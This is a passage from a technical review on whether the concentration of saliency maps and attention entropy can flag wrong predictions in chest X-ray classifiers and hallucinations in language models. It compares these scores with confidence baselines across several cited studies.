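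Enrichment measures how much attribution is concentrated inside the chest region, and it can disagree with both entropy and the Gini coefficient. Suppose the chest covers the first two of four features. The maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) both have an enrichment of 2, but their entropies are 0 and 0.693 nats. The map (0, 0, 1, 0) has the same entropy as the first map, but its enrichment is 0. Entropy and Gini ignore where the attribution lies, while enrichment depends almost entirely on it. The chest X-ray results therefore apply to entropy and Gini only by analogy, because they concern a different one-number summary of the same shares.

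### Wrong flags

The main analysis covers flagged findings, where an error is a false alarm. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct flags from wrong ones. "Mirror" is the agreement between the network's outputs for an X-ray and for its mirror image. Chapagai and colleagues fitted the two combined detectors by logistic regression on half of the NIH test patients, then applied them unchanged to the other half and the outside datasets.

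| Network and dataset | Margin | Enrichment | Margin + mirror | Margin + mirror + enrichment | Change from adding enrichment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 | +0.0022 (−0.0011 to 0.0052) |
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 | −0.0087 (−0.0205 to 0.0044) |
| DenseNet-121, VinDr-CXR | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 | −0.0233 (−0.0315 to −0.0155) |
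| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 | +0.0002 (−0.0023 to 0.0024) |
| ViT-B/16, CheXpert | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 | +0.0048 (−0.0004 to 0.0104) |
| ViT-B/16, VinDr-CXR | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 | +0.0017 (−0.0037 to 0.0068) |

Enrichment alone was close to chance except for DenseNet-121 in Vietnam, and the margin did better there too. Adding enrichment to the detector calibrated at the NIH never helped noticeably. The highest upper limit in the last column is 0.0104, which rules out a gain above 0.011 for either network on any of the three datasets. In Vietnam, DenseNet-121's detector lost 0.023, and the plain margin, which needs no fitting, would have been the best choice.

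Overlap with confidence doesn't explain this null result. For flagged findings, the rank correlation between enrichment and the margin was at most 0.15 in size, so enrichment did contain information that the margin lacked, but that information had little to do with errors. According to Chapagai and colleagues, strong evidence for a finding produces a confident false alarm, and this evidence lies in the chest just as it does for a correct flag.

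The maps depended on the models' trained weights. When Chapagai and colleagues replaced the weights of the final layer with random ones, the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones for DenseNet-121 (0.03) and a slightly negative one for ViT-B/16 (−0.13). The choice of attribution method doesn't explain the result. They repeated the analysis with LIME and SHAP on up to 500 X-rays per dataset. For DenseNet-121, the AUROC of enrichment rose from 0.496 on the NIH dataset to 0.600 on the Vietnamese one with LIME, and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP, much as it had with Grad-CAM. For ViT-B/16, both methods stayed between 0.470 and 0.544 on every dataset.

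Either margin or enrichment can determine which flags to discard. In Vietnam, 56.6 per cent of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins lowered this to 42.1 per cent, and keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3 per cent. At the NIH, keeping the half with the highest enrichment raised the share of wrong flags slightly, from 63.6 to 64.8 per cent.

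The chest is large, so a map can fall inside it and still miss the disease. A stricter check is whether the map falls inside the diseased area. On 520 Stanford findings, the peak of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the area outlined by radiologists for 57.5 per cent of DenseNet-121's maps and 38.1 per cent of ViT-B/16's, compared with 88.8 per cent for other radiologists asked to mark one point. This check can't be applied to a false alarm, which has no diseased area, or to a new patient's X-ray, which nobody has outlined. Chapagai and colleagues also cite a study of the Vietnamese data by Zain and others, which concluded that overlap between a map and a radiologist's box is not evidence of a correct diagnosis.

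### Why the fitted weight changed sign

The loss in Vietnam came from the weight that the logistic regression had learned for enrichment at the NIH. There, among flags with the same margin and mirror agreement, those with higher enrichment were slightly more often wrong. The standardised weight was −0.071, so raising enrichment by one standard deviation lowered the estimated odds of a correct flag by 7 per cent. In Vietnam, flags with higher enrichment were more often correct, so the transferred weight lowered their scores when it should have raised them.

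Chapagai and colleagues then refitted the detector with labels from Vietnam, and the weight became +0.348, or 42 per cent higher odds per standard deviation. Correcting the sign for the local data removed the harm but brought no clear benefit, as the AUROC changed by only +0.009 (interval −0.008 to 0.024).

Much of the reversal probably comes from case mix, meaning which findings the network flagged at each hospital and how often each was wrong. Enlarged hearts had a median enrichment of 1.94 at both the NIH and the Vietnamese hospitals, while infiltration (hazy patches in the lung) had medians of 1.44 and 1.33, respectively. Suppose every heart map has the same enrichment and every infiltration map has the same lower one. If 40 of 100 heart flags and 60 of 100 infiltration flags are correct, enrichment has an AUROC of 0.40 across the 200 flags. At another hospital with the same maps, but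 where 60 of the heart flags and 40 of the infiltration flags are correct, the AUROC is 0.60.

The results for single findings fit this account. Chapagai and colleagues computed a separate AUROC for each combination of finding and site with at least 20 correct and 20 wrong flags. For DenseNet-121, the median was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Vietnam, compared with pooled values of 0.484 and 0.618. Enrichment exceeded chance in only 3 of 20 combinations for DenseNet-121 and none of 23 for ViT-B/16. The margin exceeded chance in 14 and 18 of them, respectively.

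Entropy and Gini could have the same problem, because an enlarged heart takes up much more of an X-ray than a small nodule does.

Label noise may also contribute. The NIH labels come from written reports, and some "false alarms" there are probably real findings that the reports or the software missed. Maps for these cases would look like those for correct flags because both mark actual disease. The Vietnamese labels are cleaner, which should make any real relation easier to see. Label noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because Stanford's labels also came from radiologists and enrichment stayed at chance there. The X-ray views also differed. All the Vietnamese images were taken from back to front, while almost two in five NIH images and most Stanford images with a recorded view were taken from front to back.

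### Missed findings

When the network doesn't flag a finding, an error is a missed disease. For DenseNet-121, the relation between enrichment and correctness was much stronger among these unflagged findings and ran in the opposite direction from the second hypothesis.

| Network and dataset | Margin | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment, fitted at the NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.830 | 0.351 | 0.0000 |
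| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.697 | 0.300 | +0.0014 |
| DenseNet-121, VinDr-CXR | 0.842 | 0.221 | +0.0018 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.817 | 0.582 | +0.0004 |
| ViT-B/16, CheXpert | 0.585 | 0.403 | +0.0076 |
| ViT-B/16, VinDr-CXR | 0.814 | 0.519 | +0.0027 |

An AUROC of 0.221 means that in 78 per cent of pairs, the missed finding's map was more concentrated on the chest than the correct negative's. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that the missed findings were near misses, in which the disease fell just short of the threshold but still left strong evidence in the chest. A healthy X-ray has no such evidence to mark. A doctor who checked only the decisions with scattered maps would therefore have tended to review correct negatives instead of missed findings. With ViT-B/16, the reversal appeared only at Stanford.

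A near miss also has a small margin, so confidence already captures most of this. The rank correlation between enrichment and the margin ranged from −0.36 to −0.50 for DenseNet-121's unflagged findings. At Stanford, however, the margin had an AUROC of 0.697, which left more room for improvement, and enrichment with its sign reversed would have had about the same AUROC, 0.700.

Refitting the detectors with local labels did improve detection of missed findings. At Stanford, adding enrichment raised the AUROC by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 (interval 0.020 to 0.041) and by 0.052 for ViT-B/16 (0.028 to 0.078). In Vietnam, it raised DenseNet-121's by 0.024 (0.018 to 0.029). These are the only clear improvements from enrichment in the study. For DenseNet-121, they depended on enrichment weights of −0.50 and −0.71 at the two outside sites, compared with −0.01 at the NIH, so nobody could have learned these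 weights before moving the network to those sites.

Case mix may also account for some of these gains, because the detectors don't include the name of the finding and the separate analysis by finding covers only flags.

### Limitations of the chest X-ray study

Chapagai and colleagues list several limitations. The NIH labels are noisy, and some findings were rare at the outside sites. Stanford had only 10 lesions and 16 collapsed lungs, so estimates for these are imprecise. Most estimates for individual findings have intervals about 0.2 wide. The researchers added the local refitting, the analysis by finding and the comparison of discarded flags after the planned analysis, and call them exploratory.

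They also studied only one summary of each map, its enrichment. Other statistics might behave differently, and they suggest trying disagreement between attribution methods. For DenseNet-121, enrichment from LIME had a rank correlation of only 0.06 to 0.45 with enrichment from Grad-CAM or SHAP. They ran LIME and SHAP only on subsets because both require a lot of computation, and they didn't try attribution methods designed for transformers. They also didn't ask radiologists to use the maps, and a doctor might find information in a map that enrichment doesn't capture.

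Entropy, for example, could separate cases that enrichment can't, such as a true nodule with a compact map and a false alarm with a diffuse one, when both maps lie inside the chest. A direct test would repeat the same design with attribution entropy in place of enrichment. The closest test so far seems to be Opoku and Banahene's comparison on tabular data, in which confidence beat both entropy and Gini, but it didn't measure how much either one adds to confidence.

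### Explanations for handing cases to a person

A system can defer, meaning it withholds its answer or passes the case to a person, when a score signals doubt. Chapagai and colleagues cite work by Ademola and Bodhani that combined explanation quality with confidence to decide when to defer chest X-rays. That study used a single dataset, and Chapagai and colleagues describe its gains as marginal. In their own result, enrichment could add at most 0.011 AUROC to such a system for flagged findings before deployment, and at most 0.024 after local refitting.

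*Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) trains a second model, a calibrator, to predict whether a text model's answer is correct, using features that combine the input words with their attribution scores. The paper focuses on applying the text model to a new domain, where it makes frequent mistakes, and the system returns no answer when the calibrator expects an error. Because the features include the words themselves, the calibrator can learn that attribution on certain kinds of word predicts an error. Entropy discards the information about which words received the attribution. The calibrator needs labelled examples of right and wrong answers for training.

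### Clustering the highlighted parts of X-rays

*A Saliency-based Clustering Framework for Identifying Aberrant Predictions* (Tersol Montserrat, Loftus and Daihes, 2023) also considers which part of the image the saliency map marks. It calls predictions aberrant if they rest on the wrong part of the image, even when they are correct. For example, a network that reports a broken leg because of a foreign object elsewhere in an animal's X-ray has made an aberrant prediction, and its confidence may be high.

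They started with a classifier that SignalPET, a veterinary company, already used to find limb fractures. For each X-ray, they made a Grad-CAM map, cropped the X-ray to the highlighted area, and fed the crop and the map to a second network, which they had tuned on a small labelled set. This network turned each pair into a list of numbers, and a nearest-neighbour method sorted the lists into six clusters. They chose six partly by inspecting the pictures, so that the clusters would match visible features such as vertical lines, horizontal lines and medical devices. The dataset had 3,970 X-rays, a fifth of which they held out for testing.

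Veterinary radiologists then reviewed a sample of crops that missed the marked fracture. In one cluster, they judged 81 per cent of these crops aberrant, compared with 25 per cent in another and less than 5 per cent in three others. In the last cluster, they considered all the highlighted areas worth examining. The cluster with the 81 per cent rate contained most of the "zoomed-out" crops, which cover a large part of the picture. This somewhat supports the scatter view, because a map spread over a wide area should produce a large crop.

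Removing the bad clusters raised precision, the share of reported fractures that were real, from 76.8 per cent to between 91.8 and 100 per cent in the remaining clusters. Recall, the share of real fractures found, fell by 7.2 per cent. For the cluster with 25 per cent aberrant crops, the text gives a precision of 91.5 per cent, but the chart's caption gives 0.

Tersol Montserrat and colleagues don't compare the clusters with confidence. Raising the original classifier's threshold would normally also raise precision and lower recall, and it might have raised precision as much for the same 7.2 per cent loss of recall. Their result therefore can't show that the maps caught errors which confidence missed. They also note that someone has to redo the clustering by hand each time the company retrains the classifier, and SignalPET owns the data, which makes independent checks difficult. The second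 network receives the cropped image as well as the map, so it can recognise a screw or a bone edge, which no measure computed from the shares alone could do.

### Monitoring a hospital and warning about a patient

A score that can't identify single errors may still detect that a hospital's data have changed, because averages over many cases reveal small differences. Suppose the mean entropy of the maps is a tenth of a standard deviation higher at a new hospital than at the original one. The entropy of a single map is then almost useless for telling which hospital it came from, with an AUROC of 0.53. With 5,000 maps from each hospital, though, the difference between the means is five times its standard error and would be easy to detect.

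This happened in the chest X-ray study. ViT-B/16's median enrichment for flags was 0.20 higher at Stanford than at the NIH, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Yet enrichment separated correct from wrong flags at Stanford with an AUROC of only 0.536.

Even for a whole hospital, the direction of such a change is hard to interpret. Chapagai and colleagues had expected enrichment to fall at new hospitals. With DenseNet-121, it fell for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Vietnam, and rose for none. But enrichment pooled over all findings barely changed, because the mix of findings had also changed, so monitoring only the pooled figure would have missed these drops. With ViT-B/16, enrichment in Vietnam fell for four findings and rose for two. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that a shift in explanations doesn't by itself show that decisions have become less reliable.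 They also cite a study by Mamun and others in which attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable at outside hospitals while the network's calibration got worse.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor for tabular data that uses the full list of SHAP values. The monitor computes these values for held-out rows from the training distribution and for new rows, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the monitored model uses the new data in the same way as the old. GAIA instead scores how unfamiliar each individual input is.

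In one artificial test, a model predicted the product of two columns that had a correlation of 0.2 only in the new data. Statistical tests on each column separately found no change, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60 on 50,000 rows. The same tests on the SHAP values gave p-values below $10^{-147}$. On US census data, a model trained on Californians in 2014 predicted whether people's commutes took more than 20 minutes. The monitor found the least change in California in 2018 and the most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

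Mougan and colleagues state that their monitor can't predict a loss of accuracy without labels, because the relation between the inputs and the right answers may have changed too. The monitor can also detect a shift when accuracy hasn't fallen. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a model that adds two columns, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. In the new data the columns swap ranges. The attributions shift, but the predictions keep the same distribution, and they remain just as accurate because the true answer is still the sum.

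A monitor based on entropy or the Gini coefficient would not detect this shift. If attributions equal the column values, as in the paper's example, a row with attributions of 0.5 and 1.5 becomes one with 1.5 and 0.5. The shares only swap places, so the distribution of either measure does not change.

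## Attention entropy in vision transformers and language models

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models and many image classifiers, computes something like a saliency map while it produces its answer. It splits the input into tokens, which are patches of a picture or pieces of words, and gives each token three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, an attention head compares that token's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token it can use and turns the results into weights:

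$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The head then adds up the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

Attention entropy is the easiest concentration score to compute in a transformer. The attention weights for token $i$ are non-negative and sum to one, so they fit the entropy formula without any choices about how to handle signs, baselines or scaling. The network already computes these weights in the forward pass, so no backward pass is needed.

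### Heads, layers and the length of the text

Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every token has 1,024 rows of attention weights. The method used to combine these rows into one entropy score can change the result greatly. Suppose the 32 heads of a layer each put all their weight on a different token. The average of their entropies is 0, but averaging the weights first gives an even row over 32 tokens, with an entropy of 3.47 nats. Taking the largest weight at each position also gives an even row, but its values sum to 32 and must be rescaled to sum to 1 before computing the entropy.

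Attention entropy also depends on the length of the text. In most language models a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so the attention row at position $k$ has a maximum entropy of $\ln k$. A head that always spreads its weight evenly has an entropy of 3.00 nats at position 20 and 5.99 at position 400. Long answers therefore tend to have higher average entropy than short ones, even if the heads behave the same way throughout.

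This is a problem for error detection because wrong answers tend to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length alone was a strong signal of error. Dividing each entropy by $\ln k$ doesn't fully solve the problem, because a head that always splits its weight equally between two tokens then scores lower in longer texts. It is safer to include length in the baseline that attention entropy has to beat.

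### Revealing a photograph in order of attention

*A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* tested whether concentrated attention means a network needs to see less of a picture. It used DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, on ImageNet photographs. DINO has an extra token that collects information from all the patches, and that token's attention in the last layer gives a 14 × 14 map for each head. The study combined these maps by taking the maximum at each position.

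The experiment revealed small squares of the photograph one at a time, over ten "looks", each around the highest remaining point of the map. After each look, a classifier classified the object. Accuracy rose much faster than with randomly placed squares, so the maps marked informative regions. The exception was maps from the first layer, which did worse than random placement.

Higher entropy in the saliency map was only weakly associated with the network needing more looks to recognise an object. A low-entropy map had been expected to mark one compact object, recognisable after a look or two, so that entropy could determine how many looks to allow. Some objects fell entirely inside the first square and still needed more looks, perhaps because the network relied on their surroundings, while some photographs with scattered maps needed only a few. When the looks were random, higher entropy went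 with fewer looks, possibly because a random square is more likely to land on a large object.

One result fits the scatter view better. Every photograph that the network recognised in full but never from the revealed squares had an entropy of at least 6.0. That exceeds the maximum of 5.28 nats for 196 patches, so the unit is presumably bits, which would make 6.0 equivalent to 64 effective patches. The value could also be this high because the map wasn't rescaled after taking the maximum. However, these failures involved cropped pictures, so they don't show whether entropy could detect errors on whole pictures. The network also tended to be most confident in full view about the photographs it recognised after few looks, and the study didn't test whether entropy adds information beyond confidence.

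Entropy over patches also depends on the size of the object. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) instead measures entropy over segmented objects, to detect objects that a vision-language model mentions but that are not in the image. If 40 patches of one object share all the attention equally, the entropy over patches is 3.69 nats, while the entropy over objects is 0.

### Attention to the preceding token

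Language models sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucinations. Sequence probability and perplexity are two simple confidence baselines for detecting them. Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Perplexity is based on the average of their logarithms, which corrects for length.

In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII. The right answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model's answer included a falcon. One head in layer 29 gave fairly high weight to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. Most other heads gave the preceding token little weight at any point.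 Averaging over all heads largely hid the difference between correct and incorrect answers.

Their method, RAUQ, first selects the head in each layer that gives the highest average weight to the preceding token. It then computes a confidence $c_i$ for each token of the answer:

$$c_i = \alpha P_i + (1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

Here $P_i$ is the token's probability, $a_i$ is the selected head's weight on the preceding token, and $\alpha$ is a constant, set to 0.2 for models without instruction tuning. The first token's confidence is its probability. If $P_i$ and the preceding token's confidence $c_{i-1}$ are both 0.9, an attention weight of 0.8 gives a confidence of 0.76, and a weight of 0.1 gives 0.25. RAUQ averages $-\ln c_i$ over the answer for each layer in the middle third of the model and uses the highest average as its uncertainty score.

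Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on twelve datasets. The table gives the AUROC for detecting poor answers, averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Falcon-3 10B. "Attention Score" is an earlier method that averages the logarithms of attention weights without selecting heads.

| Score | Question answering | Summaries | Translation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.518 | 0.552 | 0.544 | 0.538 |
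| Sequence probability | 0.720 | 0.649 | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Perplexity | 0.714 | 0.711 | 0.704 | 0.710 |
| RAUQ | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.718 | 0.716 |

RAUQ had the highest mean, but it beat perplexity by only 0.006, and perplexity did better on summaries. RAUQ adds less than 1 per cent to the running time, so even a small gain may be worthwhile.

Most of RAUQ's performance comes from the token probabilities. Vazhentsev and colleagues also report a prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much average answer quality improves when a system discards the most uncertain answers. The ratio is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. For Llama, attention weights alone reached 0.144, even with the selected heads and without the prompt, while perplexity reached 0.370 and RAUQ 0.413. For two instruction-tuned models, RAUQ uses the entropy of the next-token probabilities and an $\alpha$ of 0.9,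 which gives attention less weight. It scored 0.379, compared with 0.365 for the average entropy alone.

RAUQ also doesn't measure concentration. If all of a head's attention weight shifts from the preceding token to one earlier token, RAUQ's confidence falls, but the entropy of the attention row stays at 0.

### Entropy as a sign of wrong answers

More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, compared attention entropy with output probabilities. They gave mathematics problems to two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At each step of a solution, they averaged the entropy over the heads of each layer, then took the standard deviation of these averages across the layers. They expected sound reasoning to have stable entropy from layer to layer. High entropy alone doesn't raise this score. If four layers all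 have an entropy of 3 nats, the standard deviation is 0, but if their entropies are 1, 3, 1 and 3 nats, it is 1.

They trained one logistic regression on this measure, the mean and maximum attention entropy, and an attention-based confidence score. They trained a second on only the output probabilities and their entropy. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong final answers on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems).

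| Problems and model | Output features | Attention features | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 0.690 | 0.699 | +0.009 (0.003 to 0.015) |
| MATH-500, 1.5 billion | 0.626 | 0.675 | +0.049 (0.031 to 0.067) |
| MATH-500, 3 billion | 0.582 | 0.658 | +0.076 (0.057 to 0.095) |

On MATH-500 with the larger model, combining the attention and confidence features gave the highest AUROC, which is better evidence that attention adds information beyond confidence. But that test had only 254 problems, and the intervals are probably too narrow because they come from 50 overlapping splits of the same data.

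The length of the solution could explain part of the gain, because More and Pawar didn't normalize the entropies or include length in their output features. If one layer always had 20 per cent of the maximum entropy and another always had 80 per cent, the standard deviation between them would be 0.90 nats at position 20 and 1.80 at position 400. Long solutions would then look unstable even if nothing else changed. The fitted weights only partly support the scatter view, because a high maximum entropy predicted failure but the weight for mean entropy had the opposite sign.

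Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, tested four models on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 3,610 from NQ-Open, which come from Google searches. For each attention head, they computed the entropy of the full attention matrix and several measures of how much attention tokens give to other tokens instead of themselves. A linear classifier trained on these features to detect hallucinations had an AUROC between 0.735 and 0.853. Adding entropy to the other features raised the AUROC by 0.004 to 0.017 in all sixteen combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature. The paper compares the classifier with other hallucination detectors but not with token probability, so the results don't show whether it improves on the model's own confidence.

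In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, attention was more scattered for wrong answers, as the scatter view predicts. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, however, average entropy hardly differed between right and wrong answers, and in most heads tokens attended more to themselves when the answer was wrong. An entropy threshold chosen for Llama would therefore be of little use for Phi-4.

The text's length may also affect this entropy. If the entropy is computed over complete rows, each of the $n$ tokens' rows holds $1/n$ of the total weight, so the entropy of the whole table is $\ln n$ plus the average entropy of the rows. Doubling the text's length then adds 0.69 nats even if the average row entropy stays the same.

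### High scores on HaluEval

The highest AUROCs for plain attention entropy come from *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026). Aiersilan gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions, each with a true or false answer supplied by the benchmark. The score was the entropy of the last answer token's attention, averaged over the heads of one layer. Aiersilan tried the first, middle and last layers and reported the best.

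On HaluEval-QA, where the prompt includes a passage with the relevant facts, the AUROC was between 0.866 and 0.941, and the first layer did best for all three models. On TruthfulQA, which has no such passage, the AUROC was between 0.489 and 0.603. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer.

Answer length is a simpler explanation for at least part of the HaluEval result. According to *Chainpoll* (2023), the false answers in HaluEval's question set average 66 characters and the true ones 14. Ninety per cent of the true answers are under 25 characters, but only 5 per cent of the false ones are. A rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.925 without using a language model. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports a score of 0.98 on HaluEval for a baseline that uses only the text, compared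 with 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

The extra length wouldn't raise the maximum entropy much when a long passage comes before the answer. But longer answers may also end in different words or punctuation, and the first layer computes its attention weights from the tokens and their positions, before information has passed between tokens. Its weights therefore seem more likely to reflect these surface differences than whether the passage supports the answer. The models also read answers they hadn't written, so this experiment tests how well entropy separates true text from false text, not how well it detects a model's own mistakes.

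### Heads that put their attention on the first token

The attention weights in a row must sum to one, so a head must attend to some token even if none is relevant. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which every later token can attend to. Jalilifard and colleagues call such tokens attention sinks and list them among the limitations of their method, because it can't distinguish a harmless sink from a real failure to use the context.

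When an attention head puts most of its weight on the first token, entropy mostly measures that token's share. Suppose a row covers 100 tokens and the first has 95 per cent of the weight. The entropy is 0.20 nats if the other 5 per cent is all on one token, and 0.43 if it is spread evenly over the remaining 99. Both values are close to the minimum of 0, even though the remaining weight is distributed very differently. If the first token's share falls to 80 per cent and the rest stays evenly spread, the entropy rises to 1.42.

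Removing the first token and rescaling the rest clearly separates the first two cases, with entropies of 0 and 4.60 nats. However, the result depends on only 5% of the original weight, so small fluctuations could have a large effect. Reporting the first token's share alongside the entropy of the rest would show which of the two changes when an answer is wrong. Punctuation can also act as a sink, so removing the first token may not be enough.

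### Whether selected heads transfer

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) also examined attention to the preceding token. For most heads, this attention had almost no correlation with hallucination. A few heads showed a moderate correlation, positive for some and negative for others. A researcher who searches through a thousand heads is likely to find some that predict hallucination on the data at hand, and has to check both the choice of heads and the sign of the correlation on new data.

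RAUQ avoids part of this problem by selecting heads separately for each answer, without labels. In layers 12 and 13 of Llama, it selected the same head every time for both translation and conversational questions. In layer 10, it selected head 10 for 87.5 per cent of the translations but head 0 for 95.2 per cent of the questions. Head numbers have no shared meaning across separately trained models, so only the rule for selecting a head can transfer to another model.

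Detectors trained on labelled answers transferred poorly between tasks. Lookback Lens compares each head's attention to the prompt with its attention to the answer so far, and feeds the resulting ratios to a linear classifier. When Vazhentsev and colleagues tested it on Llama, its prediction rejection ratio was 0.495 when trained on the same task, but 0.166 when trained only on the other tasks. RAUQ, which isn't trained on labelled answers, scored 0.432.

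### The dispute over attention as explanation

To serve as an error score, attention entropy only has to differ between right and wrong answers. Interpreting high entropy as a lack of clear evidence also assumes that the attention weights show which inputs the prediction depended on. Jain and Wallace disputed that assumption in 2019, arguing that attention is not explanation.

They made two main arguments, based on simple recurrent networks with an attention layer. The first, as *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) summarises it, was that the words with high attention were not necessarily those that gradients identified as important. The second was that they could often find very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. If two sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither seems to be the reason for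 it.

An attention head's output is the sum of the tokens' values, each multiplied by its attention weight, so the entropy of the weights can change while the output stays the same. If two tokens both have a value of 1, weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) both give an output of 1, but their entropies are 0.69 and 0.33 nats. A token with a small weight can also supply most of the output. With weights of (0.95, 0.05) and values of (0.01, 1), the second token supplies 84 per cent of it.

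Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to both arguments. They questioned whether attention has to agree with other importance measures to be valid, since this assumes that the other measures are right. They also noted that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately from the parameters that compute them. A trained network uses the same parameters for every input, so an alternative set of weights that works for one sentence may be one the network could never produce. They added that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

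Later tests fall between these positions. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of importance and recorded how soon the predicted class changed. Attention weights combined with their gradients ranked the words better than attention weights alone. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work arguing that the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

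### From attention to gradient-based maps

A result for attention entropy is weak evidence about the entropy of a gradient-based map. The DINO maps are the same whichever class someone wants to explain, whereas a gradient map is specific to one output. In later layers, each token also holds information from many others, so a high weight on the token for "dog" doesn't necessarily mean that the word "dog" mattered. Attention weights also have no signs, so they don't show whether a token's value vector counts for or against the answer. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers try to make attention faithful when saliency methods already exist for that purpose.

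Vazhentsev and colleagues tested a gradient-based replacement for the attention weights in RAUQ. They applied Integrated Gradients to the layer that follows attention in each block of Llama and divided the scores into artificial "heads". The average prediction rejection ratio on seven datasets was 0.440, compared with 0.444 for the original RAUQ. Both versions scored higher than two confidence measures on the same datasets, sequence probability (0.403) and perplexity (0.377).

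It is less clear that the gain depends on the detail of either set of scores. Replacing the attention weight in the formula with a constant 1 lowers the average to 0.329, but the published comparisons don't seem to include a constant between 0 and 1. Such a constant would also make the influence of earlier tokens fade, and might account for some of the improvement. The replacement also concerns the score linking a token to the one before it, whereas entropy depends on the whole row. Two methods can give that link the same score but distribute the rest of the row differently.
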